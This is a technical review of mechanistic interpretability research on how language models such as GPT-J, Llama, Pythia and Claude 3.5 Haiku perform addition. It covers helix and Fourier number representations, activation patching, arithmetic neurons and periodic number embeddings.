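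Zhou and colleagues could also examine the layers of Phi-2 and GPT-J. In both models, the averaged spectra of the last 15 attention and MLP layers had spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

Layer outputs can therefore be periodic without fine-tuning. However, these spectra reveal no more about what the layers compute than GPT-2-XL's do. Zhou and colleagues didn't filter the waves out of these two models, so they didn't test whether the models depend on them.

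### The helix and the patching test

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran such a test on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, again without changing the models' weights. They prompted GPT-J and Pythia with the instruction "Output ONLY a number." followed by the sum, as in "15+93=". For Llama, they replaced the instruction with a statement that a correct addition problem follows. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

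They model the residual stream at the token for the first number, a, as

h(a) = C·B(a)

where B(a) lists the nine values of the helix: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix C is the direction in which the model stores one of these values. To find C at each layer, they reduced the vectors to their first 100 principal components, fitted C by linear regression and converted the result back to full size. They took periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spikes in GPT-J's spectrum. They chose 100 partly because it was strong there and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

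A close fit would only show that the helix describes the vectors, so they used activation patching to check whether the model can calculate with it. Suppose the clean prompt is "15+93=" and the corrupted one is "40+93=". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit for 108, the clean answer.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the vector at the token for 15.
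3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the vector at the token for 40 with the one for 15.
4. Measure how much the logit for 108 has risen.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums the model could solve. They then repeated the test with approximations in place of the true vector. If the helix contains everything about 15 that the model needs, inserting C·B(15) should raise the logit as much as the true vector does. These are the results for GPT-J at the layer where each version did best:

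| Vector inserted | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| True vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree 9 | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect with nine values instead of 4,096 coordinates. The first nine principal components keep more of the variation among the vectors than any other nine directions could, but the helix recovers more of the effect, so it must capture variation that matters more for the sum. The polynomial also has nine terms, but it recovers little more than a third of the effect because it can't fit a wave that repeats every 2 or 5 numbers.

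Leaving out the linear part makes little difference, partly because the circle of period 100 can substitute for it. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, a and the sine of 2πa/100 have a correlation of −0.78. In Pythia, the best helix with a single circle used period 100, and the most useful periods to add next were 10, 5 and 2, in that order.

Several controls make it unlikely that the helix succeeds merely because it is flexible. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still did better than the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, patching with the helix had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream harmed GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector. They don't report a comparison with random directions, but general damage is a less likely explanation here than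 for the filters in GPT-2-XL, because the helix uses only nine of GPT-J's 4,096 directions, or 0.2%.

The logit measure also has a weakness, because it tracks only the score of the correct answer. If that answer is 108, the measure can't distinguish a fit that raises only the score of 108 from one that raises the scores of 98 and 118 just as much.

### Tasks where the helix does worse

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on five other tasks to see whether the helix captures everything GPT-J stores about a number:

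| Task | True vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix beats the principal components on subtraction and parity but not on the other three tasks. On division, it does no better than the polynomial, perhaps because the size of *a* largely determines the answer. The equation result is the most surprising, since the solution is *a* itself and the model only has to repeat the number. GPT-J's vectors must therefore contain something useful about numbers that the helix's nine values leave out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept this and limit their claim to addition.

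### Adding by angles

On the circle of period 10, adding the angles for 5 and 3, which are 180° and 108°, gives 288°, the position of 8. A network has no direct access to the angles, only to their cosines and sines, but two identities give the new point from the old ones:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

For 5 + 3, the four inputs are cos 180° = −1, sin 180° = 0, cos 108° = −0.31 and sin 108° = 0.95. The new cosine is (−1)(−0.31) − (0)(0.95) = 0.31, and the new sine is (0)(−0.31) + (−1)(0.95) = −0.95. The point (0.31, −0.95) represents 8 and every other number ending in 8. The inputs for 15 + 93 are identical, so they give the same point.

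This account of addition comes from Nanda and colleagues, who found that small transformers trained on modular addition turn it into rotation about a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), the network first represents both numbers by cosines and sines at a few key frequencies. Its attention and MLP layers then compute the cosine and sine of the sum, and its output matrices convert these into a score for each candidate answer.

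Ordinary addition also needs the linear part, because its sums don't wrap around. The sums in GPT-J's test go up to 198, and without the linear part the model couldn't distinguish 30 from 130, for example. This part is easy to add, because if one vector has a component of 60 in some direction and another has 70, their sum has 130 in that direction.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether addition could be done on the line alone. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but over this range that still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact answers. Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 put neighbouring numbers much further apart, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that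 models use them as a form of error correction.

### The missing multiplication step

Both identities multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, so adding the two vectors is not enough. The points for 5 and 3 are (−1, 0) and (−0.31, 0.95). Their sum, (−1.31, 0.95), lies at 144°, which is halfway between the two points' angles and half of the required 288°.

A network can still use this halfway point if a later step doubles its angle. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks similar to those of Nanda and colleagues often learn a different method, called the Pizza algorithm, and that some contain several imperfect copies of it. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch it from one algorithm to the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work showing that the MLP layer in a Pizza network converts the half-angle wave into the full-angle wave. On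 a circle of period 10, the method cannot add pairs such as 8 and 3, because their points are opposite each other and sum to zero.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, but they didn't find the algorithm's multiplication step in the model. They note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated this step in the small networks either. The GPT-J experiments show circles for the two input numbers and for their sum, but a Pizza-like method could also fit this evidence.

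The difference between the two algorithms may matter less than it seems. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks of both kinds and describes them all as implementing approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the right answer is the number that all the groups favour. In one Pizza network trained on sums modulo 59, for example, a group favours numbers about 4 apart. The evidence from GPT-J supports this broader description better than it supports either algorithm.

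### Who does what in GPT-J

The sum has to appear at the last token, the equals sign, so Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test there. In some layers, a nine-value helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the true vector better than 27 principal components did.

They then used activation patching to measure each layer's total effect, and a variant called path patching to measure only its direct effect on the logits. On both measures, MLP layers mattered more than attention layers overall. Eleven of GPT-J's 28 MLP layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) were enough for 95% of the effect of all 28.

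Each attention layer in GPT-J has 16 heads, and each head has its own choice of which tokens to read from and what to copy. Patching 20 of the 448 heads restored 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by what they write:

| Number of heads | Layers | Tokens they read from | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9–14, with two in 16 and 18 | The two numbers | Helices for a and b |
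| 4 | 15–18 | The two numbers and the last token | Helices for a, b and a + b |
| 5 | 24–26, with one in 19 | The last token | Helix for a + b, directly to the logits |

The calculation has three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the sum. Their outputs look more and more like the helix for a + b, and they affect the logits mostly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the helix fits the MLP outputs less well and more of their effect on the logits is direct, which suggests that MLP layers 19 to 27 turn the sum into scores for the possible answers.

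The stages overlap somewhat. The four heads in layers 15 to 18 also write the helix for a + b and may help to build it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted every head to either carrying the two numbers or writing the sum, the heads kept 70% of their effect, compared with almost 80% when these four could do both.

### Weaker results for Llama, and a second method

In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix worked well at the first number's token, but the helix for a + b was a much poorer substitute at the last token than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods, perhaps because of its different MLP design, in which each neuron multiplies two signals.

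Feucht and colleagues later located the addition in this model with a different technique. They searched the residual stream for a subspace of at most 16 dimensions whose contents they could swap between two prompts to change one input of the calculation. Besides plain sums, they used questions such as "what month is six months after August?" By layer 15, attention had copied the number of months to the last token. Just before MLP layer 18, swapping either input changed the answer as expected in over 95% of cases. Just after that layer, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping a subspace for the answer worked almost perfectly. The results for plain sums had the same pattern but were less clean.

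Llama seems to work out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. August is month 8, so the sum is 14, which the later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result for "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14. The score for 114 also rose, and in some cases it exceeded the score for 14. Periodic codes should produce this effect if nothing fixes the hundreds digit.

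### Does attention or the MLP find the last digit?

These results conflict with the account of GPT-2-XL, in which attention layers mainly determine the answer's remainder and MLP layers mainly estimate its size. In GPT-J and Llama, attention mainly copies the two numbers, and MLP layers compute the sum, including its position on the fast circles.

Differences in method probably explain part of the conflict. In GPT-J, the only model both groups examined, Zhou and colleagues found fast spikes in the outputs of both the attention and MLP layers. But the patching experiments on GPT-J indicate that MLP layers do most of the adding, so a spike in an attention layer's output does not show that attention computed the remainder.

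The choice of layers also matters, because the averaged spectra cover only about the last third of GPT-2-XL. The equivalent layers in GPT-J would be roughly 19 to 27, where the model already has the sum and is writing it out. Attention layer 40 of GPT-2-XL favours numbers with the same remainder as 108, but it may be reading out a sum that earlier layers computed. GPT-J's five late heads would favour the same numbers, and they read the sum from the last token after MLP layers have computed it.

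The filtering experiment can't distinguish copying from computing either. If GPT-2-XL's attention layers carry the last digits of 15 and 93 to the final token as fast waves, the filter could delete those digits before any MLP layer can add them. This is plausible because GPT-2's output matrix is also its embedding table, so a copy of the vector for 15 would already contain waves that the filter removes.

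Removing fast waves from GPT-2-XL's MLP layers barely lowered its accuracy, although the drop should have been larger if those layers compute the last digit. The layers may write the digit in directions that the output matrix doesn't map to fast waves, and late attention heads may then convert it into its final form. If so, filtering out fast waves would miss the digit in the MLP layers' output but remove it from the attention layers' output. Nobody has shown that this happens in GPT-2-XL. Even if it does, GPT-2-XL would still differ from GPT-J, where the MLP layers also dominate the direct effect on the logits.

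That difference could come from the models' designs or from the fine-tuning. GPT-2-XL went through its training questions 50 times, which is enough for attention layers to learn computations that they don't perform in a model trained only on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark also measured the effect of all periods together, so their results don't show how much of the MLP layers' influence in GPT-J comes from the fast circles and how much from the line and the circle of period 100.

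## Neurons and features that do the adding

In GPT-J and Llama, MLP layers build the sum, and each of these layers consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the vector at one token and computes a single number from it, its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If neuron i has activation a_i and output vector v_i, the whole layer adds

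MLP(h) = Σ a_i(h)·v_i

A researcher can therefore ask which sums activate a neuron and which answers its output vector favours.

### A collection of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked both questions about Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of them fine-tuned. Their prompts, such as "226 – 68 =", covered all four arithmetic operations with numbers up to 300.

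Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. For addition, the MLP layers and six attention heads preserved 97% of the model's performance. Three of those heads serve all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the last token. A linear probe could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so they concentrated on the last 16 layers. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers.

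When they plotted the activations of these 3,200 neurons against the two input numbers, they recognised five kinds of rule:

| Rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An input or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An input or the result leaves a certain remainder | First number is 2 modulo 5 |
| Digit pattern | The digits fit a template | Result has 6 in the tens place |
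| Identical inputs | Both numbers are equal | Subtraction, favouring 0 |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. If k prompts satisfy a rule, the procedure takes the k prompts that activate the neuron most and records a match if at least 60% of them satisfy the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplies the activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer. The procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

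The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. An unrelated neuron would score about 10% on the rule that the sum ends in 8, since a tenth of prompts fit it, but about 50% on the rule that the first number is even, since half of prompts do.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two ablations. In the first, they set all the neurons matching one rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and generally fell less on other prompts. In the second, they removed, for each prompt, neurons whose rules apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer left almost no correct answers, even at an early stage of training.

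These ablations include a matched comparison, which the filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL lacked. But neurons whose rules don't apply to a prompt are mostly inactive on that prompt, so removing them should change little regardless of what they compute. The comparison therefore shows that the labels predict when a neuron matters, but not that the neuron works by a rule.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each slightly boost the right answer, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but their own overlap figure suggests that operations share more neurons than this implies. On average, the neurons common to two operations make up 54% of the two sets combined, so two sets of 3,200 would share about 70% of their members.

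### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Individual neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so instead of interpreting them directly, the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The substitute has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning.

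From this substitute, they build an attribution graph for a single prompt:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Keep the original model's attention patterns, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer.
4. Drop the weak features and links, and group similar features by hand.

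Researchers labeled the features used in addition by plotting each one's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these plots, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for one pair of last digits appears as a grid of evenly spaced dots.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On the first, features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for the exact last digits lead to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths select 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. GPT-2-XL also combines approximation with classification, but here both paths run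 through the substitute's MLP features.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active far outside arithmetic prompts, such as when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit.

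This is good evidence that the feature matters in that prompt, but it is only one case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Their interventions also hold earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they rely most on changes in the model's final output.

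When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contains no such procedure, so Claude's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it adds.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht and colleagues interpreted neurons directly. They had already traced the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to MLP layer 18 and found a 16-dimensional subspace that contains the sum after that layer. To find neurons that write to this subspace, they kept those with more than 40% of their output vector's length inside it, compared with about 6% for a random vector. They chose the threshold by eye, and 28 neurons passed it, about 0.2% of the layer.

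They tested the 28 neurons on plain sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours. This table gives the percentage of correct answers when they changed only layer 18:

| Task | Unmodified | All other neurons set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Up to 12 months ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Up to 7 days ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
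| Up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |

Removing more than 99% of the layer does far less harm than removing these 28 neurons, so general damage can't explain the result. The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to addition, but the test doesn't cover the neurons in other layers that bring in the inputs or write out the answer.

Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum and found that it repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. To study the neurons' outputs, they used their probes for the cosine and sine of the sum, which they had trained on plain sums for every whole-number period up to 150. The probes fitted clearly at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. They also fitted well at longer periods, but the good fits were spread over many neighbouring periods. The researchers picked out 50 and 100 partly because those suit base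 10. Each neuron's output vector lines up best with the probes for the period at which its activation repeats.

Neurons with the same period work together. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, putting it at 144° on the period-5 circle. Each of the six neurons with this period adds a vector in the plane of that circle, and the total points roughly toward 144°. Two other neurons handle parity. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours of the wrong parity.

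### Where the multiplication could happen

Adding angles requires multiplying a wave of one number by a wave of the other, and researchers have not found this step in GPT-J. Llama's neurons could do it easily, because each one multiplies two signals, a gate and an "up" signal. For the hours task, Feucht and colleagues call 17 of the 28 neurons "split" because one signal depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add.

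If the two signals are cosines of the angles α and β, their product is

cos α · cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β)

The first term is the wave for the sum, and the second is an unwanted wave for the difference. A second neuron that computes −sin α · sin β gives the same first term and the second term with its sign flipped, so adding the two neurons' outputs leaves cos(α + β).

For plain sums, none of the 28 neurons is split, and both signals respond to both numbers. This can also work because if both signals equal cos α + cos β, their product contains 2 cos α · cos β, along with terms that other neurons must cancel. *Assign and Add* (2026) tests whether neurons in a small model trained on modular addition receive inputs of this kind, a cosine of one number plus a cosine of the other. Feucht and colleagues suggest that split neurons use the multiplication, but they don't derive the full calculation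 from the weights.

### From August to February

The shared neurons help explain why Llama can use ordinary addition for "six months after August" and then convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues also measured how often patching worked in each direction between plain sums and the other tasks at layer 18.

Inserting the result of a plain sum into a question about months made the model give the expected month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%. When the result of a month question was inserted into a plain sum, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers, such as 9 and 21 for two questions whose answer is September.

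Patching also recovered correct sums when the model's answer was wrong. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but inserting its internal result into a plain addition problem can produce 30, the correct total. This worked 63% of the time for month questions that the model answered wrongly, so converting the sum to a month seems to cause many of the errors.

The ordinary error rates support this account. The model answers every question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% when it is larger. If it added by moving around a circle of 12 months, passing December would not affect its accuracy. Probes also find no circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

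The echo at +100 fits the neurons' six periods, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it works with months because those sums are always small. The receiving sum may also contribute, since about half the sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 exceed 100, and patching a small subspace could leave some information about that sum's size in place.

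In plain addition, something outside these circles must determine the hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold missed some neurons with longer periods, because with only those 28 neurons active, most errors occur when both inputs are large. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B's last layer would help determine the hundreds digit, because the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259, with none from the 150s or 350s.

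The weekday results are less consistent. Feucht and colleagues had to assume that Monday counts as 5 to predict the patching results, but that Saturday counts as 0 to predict the steering results. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

Steering uses the probes to change the sum directly. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and moving the waves to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. With the waves at ten times their normal strength, the model gave the target answers high probability on average, even on tasks the probes weren't trained on. Results varied between individual prompts. "Seven months after January" was easy to steer to most targets, but steering "three months after January" largely failed. Such strong waves may also take the model far outside its normal range, so the patching results are better evidence because they insert values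 from real runs.

### Are rules and waves rivals?

Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features in GPT-2-XL as only part of a more complex mechanism. But a single neuron's behavior can be described either as a rule or as a sum of waves. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B's first MLP layer responds to numbers ending in 8. If its activation were 1 for those numbers and 0 for all others, the activation would equal a constant plus waves of period 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Keeping only the constant and the waves of period 10, 5 and 2 gives a blurred version of the rule, with a value of 0.6 at numbers ending in 8 and 0.22 at those ending in 7 or 9.

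A range rule is made up mostly of slow waves. If a neuron responds equally to all results from 150 to 180, about 90% of its Fourier power over the numbers 0 to 999 is at periods longer than 31. Range rules therefore correspond to approximation, and rules about last digits correspond to classification.

The matching procedure can't separate the two descriptions either. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a smooth wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 8. The top tenth of its activations all come from such sums, so it matches the rule "ends in 8" perfectly. If its output vector follows the same wave, the multiplication step changes the match to "3 modulo 5", because both factors are negative at sums ending in 3 and their product is as high there as at 8. One real neuron in Llama's last layer matched the rule for a 6 in the tens place, but its ten highest-scoring numbers all end in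 63 or 64, which fits a peak that repeats every 100 numbers just as well.

The Claude study's method favours finding rules. A wave of period 10 is active to some degree at nearly every last digit, but the substitute model learns features that are mostly inactive, so it would tend to split such a wave into separate features for separate digits. With 30 million features, it also has room for an entry for each of the 100 pairs of last digits, whether or not the original model stores them separately.

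The number of neurons in Llama suggests that it adds with waves rather than a lookup table. A full table for remainders modulo 5 needs 25 entries, but this layer has only six period-5 neurons. Adding angles needs just four products of sines and cosines, whatever the period. One of the six neurons has a gate that responds to hours divisible by 5 and an up signal that responds when the number of hours to add is 1 modulo 5. By itself it looks like a table entry, much like Claude's feature for 6 + 9. But the six neurons can cover all 25 cases only if they work together, as the arrows on the period-5 plane suggest they do.

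Some rules don't fit the six periods. One neuron for subtraction in Llama 3 8B responds to results divisible by 8 and favours some of them, such as 192, 384, 288 and 576. Divisibility by 8 depends on the last three digits, but any combination of the six waves repeats every 100 numbers. The rule for identical inputs depends on the difference between the numbers, not their sum. If such neurons matter much, the Fourier account is incomplete, as Nikankin and colleagues claim.

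Researchers also disagree about whether the whole process is an algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the clearest case of one, a small network that performs the same rotation on several circles at once. Llama's layer 18 is more like this network than like an unordered collection of rules. Nikankin and colleagues cite the models' mistakes as evidence against an algorithm, but a network that adds angles imprecisely would also make mistakes. They found that prompts answered wrongly had more matching neurons than prompts answered correctly, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer. Missing rules therefore don't explain the errors, and weak or imprecise signals could occur with either an algorithm or a collection of rules.

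Three measurements could distinguish between the descriptions. The simplest is the spectrum of each neuron's activation. If a neuron responds only to numbers with a particular last digit, its spectrum has waves of period 3.3 and 2.5 as strong as those of period 10 and 5, while a pure wave has a single period. The probes in Llama covered only whole-number periods, so they couldn't detect the waves of period 3.3 and 2.5.

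Another test is to remove a neuron that matches "ends in 8" and measure how much performance drops for each last digit. If the neuron follows a sharp rule, performance should drop only on sums ending in 8. If it follows a wave with both positive and negative activations, performance should drop about as much on sums ending in 3, because on those sums the neuron normally lowers the scores of numbers ending in 8 and raises the scores of numbers ending in 3. Nikankin and colleagues grouped all the prompts outside a rule together, which would hide this pattern.

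The third test would cover all the neurons at once, using a method that *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* applies to small models. The method arranges the activations in a grid, with one input number along each side, and uses a two-dimensional Fourier transform to split the grid into waves. A researcher could do this in Llama's middle and late MLP layers, keep only the average and the waves that follow the inputs or their sum at the six periods, and run the model on sums below 100. If accuracy stayed high, the sharp edges of the rules and the exceptions such as divisibility by 8 would be unnecessary for those sums. If accuracy fell sharply but a matched set of range, remainder and digit rules preserved it, the rules would be the better description.

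## Training addition with and without periodic embeddings

Most of the models discussed so far already had periodic number embeddings when researchers studied how they add. Training one model with such embeddings and another without them tests more directly whether their periodicity helps. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on two sizes of GPT-2.

### GPT-2-XL without pretraining

The first experiment trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same addition questions used to fine-tune the pretrained model. It answered 94.44% of the test questions correctly, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained model. That is about 190 wrong answers out of 3,420 instead of 9, even though the model trained from random weights made ten times as many passes through the training questions.

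The model's number embeddings and the outputs of its last 15 layers have no spikes in their spectra. Every wrong answer was within 2 of the correct one, and many were off by exactly one. A model that reliably worked out the parity of the answer would not make off-by-one errors. Both the errors and the spectra suggest that this model only estimates the answer's size.

This model must estimate size quite precisely. If its estimates were normally distributed around the correct answer and it rounded them to the nearest whole number, 94.44% accuracy would mean a standard deviation of about 0.26. The same calculation gave about 1.4 for the fine-tuned model after the filter removed the fast waves from its layers. Damage from the filter may explain part of that gap. Learning size so exactly would also do little to reduce the training loss of a model that can use fast waves for the last digit.

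In the model trained from scratch, MLP layer 40 alone determines the prediction for the running example, 15 + 93. The model gets most unseen sums right, so it can't be looking them up. This weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that an answer appearing at a single layer is a sign of memorisation.

This experiment shows that pretraining helps, but it doesn't show that the embeddings are the reason, because pretraining shaped all 1.5 billion of the model's weights.

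### Pretrained embeddings in an untrained network

To isolate the effect of the embeddings, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on addition. Trained from scratch, it reached 53.95% accuracy. They then copied in the pretrained embedding table, kept it fixed during training, and again started all the other weights at random. The model now reached 100% with each of five random seeds, and it learned much faster.

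All the runs used 27,400 training questions, batches of 16 and the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero:

| Model | Pretrained parts | Passes through the questions | Initial learning rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | All | 50 | 0.00001 | 99.74% |
| GPT-2-XL | None | 500 | 0.0001 | 94.44% |
| GPT-2-small | None | 700 | 0.00005 | 53.95% |
| GPT-2-small | Embeddings only | 700 | 0.00005 | 100% |

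GPT-2-small, in the third row, learned something general about addition, but not precisely enough. If it had only memorised its training sums, it could have done little better on new ones than guess the most common answer, 260, which is right less than 0.4% of the time. It did worse than GPT-2-XL trained from scratch, but the two models differed in learning rate and number of training passes as well as size.

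The last two rows are the fairest comparison, and the difference between them is too large and consistent to be chance. The comparison also shows that a network doesn't need pretrained attention or MLP layers to learn exact addition from these questions.

Periodic embeddings could plausibly produce this effect. With random embeddings, the 521 vectors are unrelated, so the network has to learn from the sums alone how the numbers relate to each other. With a last-digit code, 15 + 93 and 25 + 83 are the same problem on the circle of period 10. Each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits occurs in roughly 270 training questions, and what the network learns from one question applies to all the others with that pair.

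### What the swap leaves open

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network can learn to use the Fourier features once it has them. However, the pretrained table also encodes the size of each number, and a network that starts with a good size code may need far less training to make it exact. The result for GPT-2-XL trained from scratch shows how well a network can add using size alone. The table also includes pretrained vectors for the words in the questions, and its vectors differ from a random table's in length and in the distances between them.

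The periodic embeddings were also frozen, while the comparison model could adjust its embeddings throughout training. This gave the comparison model more ways to fit the training questions without learning a general rule. Training a model with frozen random embeddings would show whether this difference matters.

Zhou and colleagues also don't say whether the frozen embedding table doubled as the output matrix, as it normally does in GPT-2. If it did, the output matrix had periodic features too, and these could account for some of the improvement.

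A more specific test would remove only the periodic part of the pretrained table, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one. The obvious method, deleting the waves of period 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 from the embeddings, would remove too much, because a straight line also contains some of each wave. Without them, the line would give all the numbers from 100 to 109 the same value, 104.5. The network's size code would therefore lose the last digit too, and a drop in accuracy would not be evidence about the spikes.

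A researcher could avoid this by fitting a line and the five waves to the embeddings together, then subtracting only the fitted waves. If the embeddings formed a pure line, the fitted waves would be zero and the line would stay intact. If GPT-2-small still reached 100% accuracy with the resulting embeddings, the waves would be unnecessary for the improvement. If accuracy fell sharply, but removing equally strong components that don't follow the last digit lowered it much less, the waves would be the likely cause of the improvement.

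### Writing the waves in by hand

The reverse test gives a network the waves and none of the other properties of pretrained embeddings. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, came close to this with an encoding they call Fourier Number Embedding. Instead of learning a vector for each number, FoNE computes it from a formula, with one cosine and one sine for each digit. The periods are powers of ten. For 108, the six values are:

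| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 28.8° | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 38.9° | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These values determine every digit. The first circle gives the last digit, 8. On the second, the numbers below 100 that end in 8 are 36° apart, and 28.8° is the position of 08, so the tens digit is 0. On the third, the numbers below 1,000 that end in 08 are also 36° apart, and 38.9° is the position of 108, so the hundreds digit is 1. Neighbouring whole numbers are only 0.36° apart on the third circle, but there is no need to distinguish them if the first two circles have already given the lower digits.

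FoNE adds these values to a single trainable vector that marks the token as a number (*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, 2025). When the model predicts a number, its final hidden state can be read as the same kind of code. Decimals need only shorter periods, 1 for the first decimal place and 0.1 for the second. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 12345.6789 on their project page. It takes one token in FoNE, five in Llama 3.2 and ten in Llama 2, because Llama 2 splits numbers into digits.

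Zhou and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter transformer from scratch on addition, subtraction and multiplication. With FoNE, the model did better on all three than a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which is more than 30 times as large. FoNE was the only method they tested that got every answer right on more than 100,000 test examples across these tasks. To reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, it needed 1/64 as much training data as subword or digit-by-digit embeddings. It also used a third as many tokens per number as subword embeddings and a sixth as many as digit-by-digit embeddings.

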